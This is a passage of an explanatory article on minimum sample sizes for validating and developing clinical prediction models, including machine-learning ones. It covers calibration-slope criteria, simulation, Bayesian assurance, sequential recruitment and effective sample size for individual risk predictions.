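The 2024 guide in the BMJ explains the method for a wider audience. Van Smeden is a co-author, but Riley, Snell, Archer and Collins led the earlier papers on the method, according to the contributor statement. He was among those who contributed improvements. The accompanying program, pmvalsampsize, does the calculations with one line of code in R or Stata, and a Python version followed.

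The guide's main example is the ISARIC 4C model, which van Smeden helped to develop. It predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which 43% do. The minimum is 949 people (408 events), and the slope again determines it, this time with an interval 0.3 wide. (The printed command sets the O/E width to 0.12, while the text says 0.22. Anyone who copies it would get about 1,400 people for that criterion.)

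Because a width of 0.3 for a slope means little to most doctors, Riley and colleagues advise simulating many validation studies of the planned size and plotting their calibration curves together. For the covid-19 model, they assumed perfect calibration and looked at how far the observed risks varied at the same predicted risk:

| People | Reason for this number | Typical spread of observed risk |
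|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 events | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 events | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | Slope interval 0.3 wide | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | Slope interval 0.2 wide | 5 to 10 |

They judged that the last step, which more than doubles the sample, would be hard to justify. This is a more useful argument for a sample of 949 than the slope interval alone, because it expresses the remaining error in terms of patients' risks.

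In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), including van Smeden, extended the calculations to measures common in machine learning. These measures count every prediction above a threshold as positive. They include accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For the covid-19 model at a threshold of 10%, confidence intervals 0.1 wide required between 42 and 933 people, depending on the measure, so the existing minimum of 949 was enough. The figure of 42, for sensitivity, is too low to rely on because it corresponds to only about 19 events. Even if the model flagged all 19, an exact confidence interval would run from 82% to 100%.

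Whittle and colleagues endorse these measures only when there is a strong clinical, economic or biological reason for the threshold, and only in addition to calibration and discrimination. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also criticizes the F1 score, which ignores true negatives and is hard to interpret.

### Outcomes that take time

Many models predict an event within a set period, such as three years, but some patients leave the study before the period ends. No simple formula covers this censoring, so Riley, Collins, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) use simulation in *Minimum sample size calculations for external validation of a clinical prediction model*. Researchers specify the distribution of predicted risks and the timing of events and dropouts, generate many data sets of one size, and calculate the average standard error of the slope.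 They repeat this with other sizes until the standard error reaches the target.

For a model that predicts recurrent blood clots within three years, estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.2 wide would require about 14,250 people. Riley and colleagues accepted an interval 0.4 wide, which requires 3,600, because treatment decisions depend on risks between about 3% and 20%, where the calibration curves were still fairly precise. The 3,600 figure is based on 72% of patients dropping out before three years. If only 50% drop out, about 2,400 people are enough. The reported standard errors also imply that roughly 2,000 people would be enough if most events came in the first year, while 5,800 would be needed if most came in the third.

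Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, had suggested that the simpler calculation for yes-or-no outcomes could be used here when many observations are censored. In the blood clot example, that calculation gives 1,203 people, a third of what the simulation requires, so Riley's group advises against it unless censoring is very low.

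### Bayesian alternatives

All these methods require researchers to specify the model's performance in the new population as if they knew it, although the purpose of the study is to find it out. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, including Riley, make this objection in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026). They replace each fixed value with a probability distribution based on earlier evidence. Their program, bayespmtools, draws possible values of the outcome proportion, C statistic and calibration, and simulates a validation study for each draw. Once the user chooses a general shape for the distribution of risks, these values determine the rest, which prevents the kind of conflict found in the heart valve example.

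The simulations also show how much the precision varies between studies. A sample size that gives the desired interval width on average will often give a wider interval in a single study. Researchers can instead require a 90% probability of meeting the target, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues call assurance.

For net benefit, they question whether confidence intervals are relevant. If a model has the highest expected net benefit, using it is the best choice however wide the interval is, so a validation study is valuable only if it might change the decision. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, had already measured a study's value as the net benefit expected from deciding after a study of a given size, minus that expected from deciding now.

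The 2025 preprint of the Bayesian paper again uses the covid-19 model as its example. Sadatsafavi and colleagues imagined that the model had not yet been tested in London and used the results from eight other regions as prior evidence. Under slightly different assumptions from those in the BMJ guide, the conventional method gave a sample size of 1,056 people. The Bayesian version gave 1,064 for the same average precision and 1,181 for 90% assurance. The small difference is unsurprising because the prior evidence came from about 70,000 patients and left little uncertainty about the slope. A model with only one small earlier study would be a harder test.

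Net benefit required a much smaller sample. In London, 306 people would be enough to be 90% sure of identifying the best strategy at a risk threshold of 20%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommended 522, which satisfies every criterion except the one for the slope. Increasing the sample to 1,181 would add only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit. With 522 people, the error in the calibration curve would mostly stay below 10 percentage points, except at extreme predicted risks. That precision may be enough for a hospital that only sorts patients at one threshold, but it is less satisfactory for doctors who tell patients their individual risks.

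## The 2025 argument about sample size for AI models

Riley's group derived its sample size formulas for developing regression models, but many newer clinical prediction models use machine learning. Random forests average the predictions of many decision trees, gradient boosting adds trees one at a time so that each corrects earlier errors, and neural networks pass the predictors through layers of adjustable weights. In June 2025, Riley, Ensor and colleagues addressed sample size for such models in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction*, published in The Lancet Digital Health. Van Smeden is one of the 17 authors.

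Riley and his co-authors say that most AI studies give no reason for their sample size, and that many use data sets too small to train or test a clinical prediction model. They give seven reasons why this damages a model's training, evaluation and performance, and warn of harm to patients and to the adoption of such models. They conclude that developers should calculate a minimum sample size for both training and evaluation, and point to existing software for doing so. They also discuss the difficulty of obtaining larger samples.

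Riley and colleagues link this advice to Good Machine Learning Practice, ten principles from the medical regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They say guidance on sample size is directly relevant to at least three of the ten.

Van Smeden had already told cardiologists in the European Heart Journal that AI prediction models need an adequate sample size. *5 key criteria for AI prediction models in cardiology*, in Cardiovascular Business, lists this as the fourth criterion, needed for both robust development and accurate validation.

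### Sample sizes in cancer research

A review of cancer research, *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025), supports the claim about current practice. It examined 36 studies from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Riley and Collins were on the team, but van Smeden was not. Only one study justified its sample size, with a plot of prediction error against the number of patients. The earlier review, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, found a justification in 9 of 119 studies from July 2020.

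Only 17 of the cancer studies reported enough information for Tsegaye and colleagues to use pmsampsize to calculate the minimum sample size for a regression model. Five met that minimum. Three had enough patients to estimate the overall risk but not to limit overfitting, and the other nine met none of the criteria. The median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome, compared with 75 in the 2020 studies.

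Some of the shortfall came from leaving patients out of training. The six studies that reported how many patients they excluded because of missing values had together dropped 69% of their patients. Studies that split their data at random typically kept a quarter for testing. Even if the researchers had trained their models on every available patient, the median shortfall would have been 265 events.

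The estimate is based on only 17 studies from a single month, but the true shortfall may well be larger. Tsegaye and colleagues took the C statistic from each study's own results, and an inflated C statistic lowers the calculated minimum. When they assumed 15% of the maximum R² instead, only three studies had enough patients. The shrinkage formula also underestimates the required sample size when the C statistic is above about 0.8, as Pavlou and colleagues showed, and many of these models had reported values in that range.

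Reporting guidelines have had little effect on this so far. Seven of the 36 studies cited one, and none of the seven explained its sample size. Under the 2024 TRIPOD+AI guideline, researchers should explain how they arrived at their sample size and why it is sufficient for the research question. Reviewers also assess sample size when they use PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction models. Van Smeden is its last author.

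### Whether machine learning needs more data

Flexible methods can fit curved relationships and interactions between predictors without the analyst specifying them. They can fit chance patterns just as easily, which is the usual explanation for their larger data needs. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* adds that the amount of data needed varies by algorithm.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg ran an early test in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (2014). They copied data from three groups of patients, with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury or minor head injury, 6 to 20 times to create large artificial cohorts. They fitted five methods to each cohort and used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes, so that no single method always had the advantage of matching the model behind the outcomes. Then they trained all five methods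 on samples of increasing size.

Logistic regression reached a stable C statistic at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (another flexible method) could need ten times as many or more, and were still unstable above 200. Part of this result depends on how van der Ploeg and colleagues measured data needs. They counted a model as having enough data only when its C statistic was less than 0.01 higher in the training data than in new patients. A random forest with deep trees fits its training data almost perfectly, so this gap can stay large even when the forest predicts well in new patients. In new patients, the random forests did about as well as logistic regression. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a forest's results in its own training data shouldn't be trusted than that forests need ten times as much data.

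Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, made a newer comparison, which measures performance only in new patients. Van Smeden is not an author. Their example is a model that predicts complications in women who already have pre-eclampsia, 68% of whom have one before they leave hospital. With ten parameters and an expected C statistic of 0.76, pmsampsize recommends 456 women. They simulated 1,000 studies of that size for each method and tested every model on 100,000 synthetic patients:

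| Method | Calibration slope | C statistic | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Width of 95% interval for a woman's risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 | 5 | 25 |
| Logistic regression with lasso | 0.99 | 0.74 | 5 | 24 |
| Random forest, trees 3 levels deep | 1.63 | 0.72 | 9 | 21 |
| Random forest, trees 15 levels deep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 11 | 52 |
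| Gradient boosting, trees 15 levels deep | 0.22 | 0.67 | 22 | 88 |

Logistic regression's average slope was close to the intended 0.9, while none of the tree-based models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 in any of the 1,000 studies. At a risk threshold of 50%, gradient boosting had an average net benefit of 0.35, compared with 0.36 for treating every woman without using a model.

The comparison favours regression in two ways. The true risks came from a logistic regression, so the data contained no complicated patterns that trees could capture better. The gradient boosting also used trees 15 levels deep, far deeper than usual for that method. The results show that a sample large enough for regression can be much too small for a machine-learning model, but not how many patients a well-tuned one would need.

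In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) applied 23 combinations of published method, target and model type to three case studies with 10 to 44 predictors. Machine-learning models needed, on average, roughly 5 to 10 times as many patients as logistic regression, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands. Researchers cannot simply multiply the regression minimum by this ratio, because it combines different algorithms and performance targets, and the analysis was meant to illustrate how much the answers vary.

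There is also evidence that very large samples bring little extra benefit. *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?* trained 17,248 models for 81 prediction problems in three large health databases. It counted a sample as adequate if the model's performance came within a small margin of the best achieved. The median reduction in patients was at least 9.5%, and larger when the margin was wider. Models trained on these smaller samples also used fewer predictors. The reductions were from databases far larger than a typical clinical study, so they don't support training a model on a few hundred patients.

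Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN could pose a stronger challenge to the usual argument about data needs. That argument depends on a method learning everything from the development data, but TabPFN is a neural network that its developers train on millions of artificial data tables before it is given any patient data. None of the comparisons above included a pretrained model.

### Why the regression minimum is only a floor

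The criterion for the overall risk applies to any method, but the shrinkage formula is harder to apply beyond regression. It uses the number of predictor parameters, and a random forest has no fixed number of coefficients. Tsegaye and colleagues instead count the parameters that a regression would need. In their example, researchers plan a random forest that predicts lung cancer from 37 predictors. A regression with the same predictors would have 49 parameters. With an outcome proportion of 5% and a C statistic of 0.68, it would require at least 21,586 people. They recommend using such a figure as a lower bound for the forest, reasoning that a more flexible method needs at least as much data.

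That rule of thumb is sensible, but it has exceptions. In the pre-eclampsia simulations, Riley and colleagues also tried samples of only 75 women. At that size, the shallow random forest had the same average C statistic as ordinary logistic regression, 0.68, and a smaller average error, 12 percentage points instead of 15. Restricting a tree to three levels limits overfitting, much as shrinking a coefficient does.

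The shallow forest also shows why a target for the calibration slope can mislead in models other than regression. Its average slope was 0.97 with 75 women and 1.63 with 456, so a researcher who looked only at the slope would have preferred the smaller study, even though the predictions were more accurate in the larger one. With more data, the forest's predictions were too moderate because such simple trees cannot fully separate high and low risks.

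### Calculating the sample size by simulation

The general framework avoids these problems by simulating the planned study with the planned method. Its main steps are:

1. Specify the predictors and their joint distribution, preferably from an existing or pilot data set.
2. Write down a reference model, an equation that stands in for the true relationship between the predictors and the outcome.
3. Generate a large target population and a development sample of the proposed size.
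4. Build a model on the sample with the planned method, including any tuning, and measure how far its performance in the target population falls short of the reference model's.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and then try other sample sizes.

The output includes both the average result and the probability that a single study will succeed. For the pre-eclampsia model with Bayesian ridge regression, a sample of 456 women gives an average calibration slope of 1.00 but only a 70% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,000 women.

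The method's weak point is the reference model, in which researchers must describe the relationship they are about to study. If they describe it as a simple regression, the simulation cannot show any advantage of machine learning. Riley and colleagues allow the reference model to include interactions and curved effects, and the simulation to draw from several reference models. In their example, varying the true C statistic between 0.71 and 0.82 hardly changed the results for the lasso. They call for research on how much the choice of reference model matters in other settings.

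The program pmsims, by Shamsutdinova and colleagues, automates a similar search. The user states the performance that a model would reach with a very large sample, M_ideal, and the largest acceptable loss, d. The program then looks for the smallest n that satisfies

P(performance with n patients > M_ideal − d) ≥ 0.8

To save computing time, it estimates a learning curve, which plots performance against sample size, and concentrates its simulations near the sample size likely to be needed. It has built-in support for linear, logistic and Cox regression, but users planning a machine-learning model currently have to supply their own code.

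Programs that use simulation can still recommend very different sample sizes. For a case with 10 predictors and an outcome proportion of 6.3%, pmsims recommended 3,510 patients for a calibration slope of at least 0.9 with this level of assurance, while Pavlou's program samplesizedev recommended 940 for the same criterion. In the other two cases, their recommendations differed by less than 30%.

### Deciding during recruitment

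Researchers who are still recruiting can avoid some of the guesswork by rebuilding the model as data come in and stopping recruitment when its performance is good enough. Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues proposed this method in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* (2021). Legha, Ensor and colleagues, without van Smeden, extended it in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development* (2025).

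Legha and colleagues illustrated it with acute kidney injury, which 17.3% of patients in an intensive care database developed. An earlier study suggested a C statistic of 0.78, and for six predictors the Riley criteria then gave a minimum of 342 patients, or about ten events per variable, the same as the old rule. Legha and colleagues put the patients in random order and added 100 at a time to mimic recruitment. At each step they refitted the model and used 200 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the patients so far, to correct its performance for overfitting. They stopped when the model had met the target at two consecutive steps.

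At 300 patients the corrected calibration slope was only 0.78, and it took 1,100 to reach 0.9. This was mainly because the assumed C statistic was too high. The value in the full data set was 0.67, for which the Riley criteria would have required 994 patients. If the assumed value had instead been too low, at 0.60, the criteria would have required 2,931 patients, and sequential checks would have avoided most of the additional recruitment. Allowing one predictor to have a curved effect raised the requirement from 1,100 to 1,700.

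The method has practical limits because most researchers develop models from existing data sets and cannot recruit more participants, and even ongoing studies may lack the money to continue. Legha and colleagues tested only forms of logistic regression. They left out random forests because these often have calibration problems and because a bootstrap within a bootstrap may be unreliable in small samples.

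### Precision for each patient

A model can perform well on average even when an individual patient's predicted risk depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the development data. Doctors use predictions one patient at a time, so researchers have increasingly studied how precise each prediction is in recent years. Van Smeden did not write the papers on this topic that are discussed below.

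Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express the precision as a number of patients. Suppose a doctor could observe the outcomes of N* people exactly like the new patient and simply take the proportion who had the outcome. The effective sample size is the N* at which that proportion would be as precise as the model's prediction:

N* = p(1 − p) / Var(p̂)

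Here p is the patient's risk, and Var(p̂) is how much the prediction would vary if researchers rebuilt the model on other samples of the same size. Thomassen and colleagues estimate this variance by generating new outcomes from the fitted model, refitting the model, and repeating this 200 times.

They applied this to 23,034 patients with a heart attack, using the same 15 candidate predictors of death within 30 days for five methods:

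| Method | Median effective sample size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 353 | 3 to 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 to 1,643 |

In 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had a C statistic of 0.82 or 0.83 and a calibration slope between 0.96 and 1.04, so the differences in effective sample size were almost invisible in the usual measures. For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, the standard error is about half a percentage point with an effective sample size of 2,532 and about 13 percentage points with one of 4. The random forest used default settings, so its result may reflect those settings more than random forests in general. In simulations with smaller samples, the estimates for the three machine-learning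 methods also deviated somewhat from the true values.

A prediction can have a high effective sample size and still be wrong, because Thomassen and colleagues define effective sample size on the assumption that the model is correct. A model that predicted the average risk for everyone would have an effective sample size equal to the size of the whole data set but would be useless. In the pre-eclampsia example, the shallow random forest had the narrowest intervals of the five methods but almost twice the average error of logistic regression.

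For ordinary logistic regression in large samples, the harmonic mean of N* across the development patients is approximately the number of patients divided by the number of coefficients, including the intercept. The older shrinkage criterion requires about 120 people per parameter for a fairly weak model of an outcome that affects 10% of people. A typical prediction from such a study is therefore about as precise as a proportion observed in 120 people, and a predicted risk of 10% has a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%.

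The kidney injury example fits this rule. With 1,500 patients and seven coefficients, N* is about 214, giving an interval about 10 percentage points wide at the average risk. Legha and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression needed 1,500 patients for the average width to fall to 10 points. Meeting all their criteria for individual risks required 1,800 patients, compared with 1,100 for the calibration slope. The planned 342 patients would have given an interval about 21 points wide around a risk of 17%.

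Researchers can also estimate this precision before they collect data. The variance of the estimated coefficients in a logistic regression is approximately I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information contributed by an average patient. For a patient with predictor values x, the variance of the predicted log odds is then

x′ I⁻¹ x / n

Halving an interval's width on this scale requires four times as many patients. People with unusual combinations of predictors have wider intervals, which can disadvantage minority groups with few members in the data. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to time-to-event outcomes, with a program called pmstabilityss.

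Individual risk estimates can be less precise if doctors only compare them with a threshold. In the kidney injury example, 800 patients were enough to keep the average probability of placing a patient on the wrong side of a 10% threshold at or below one in ten. Legha and colleagues advise developers to agree on such targets with patients and doctors before the analysis, but note that these conversations are rare.
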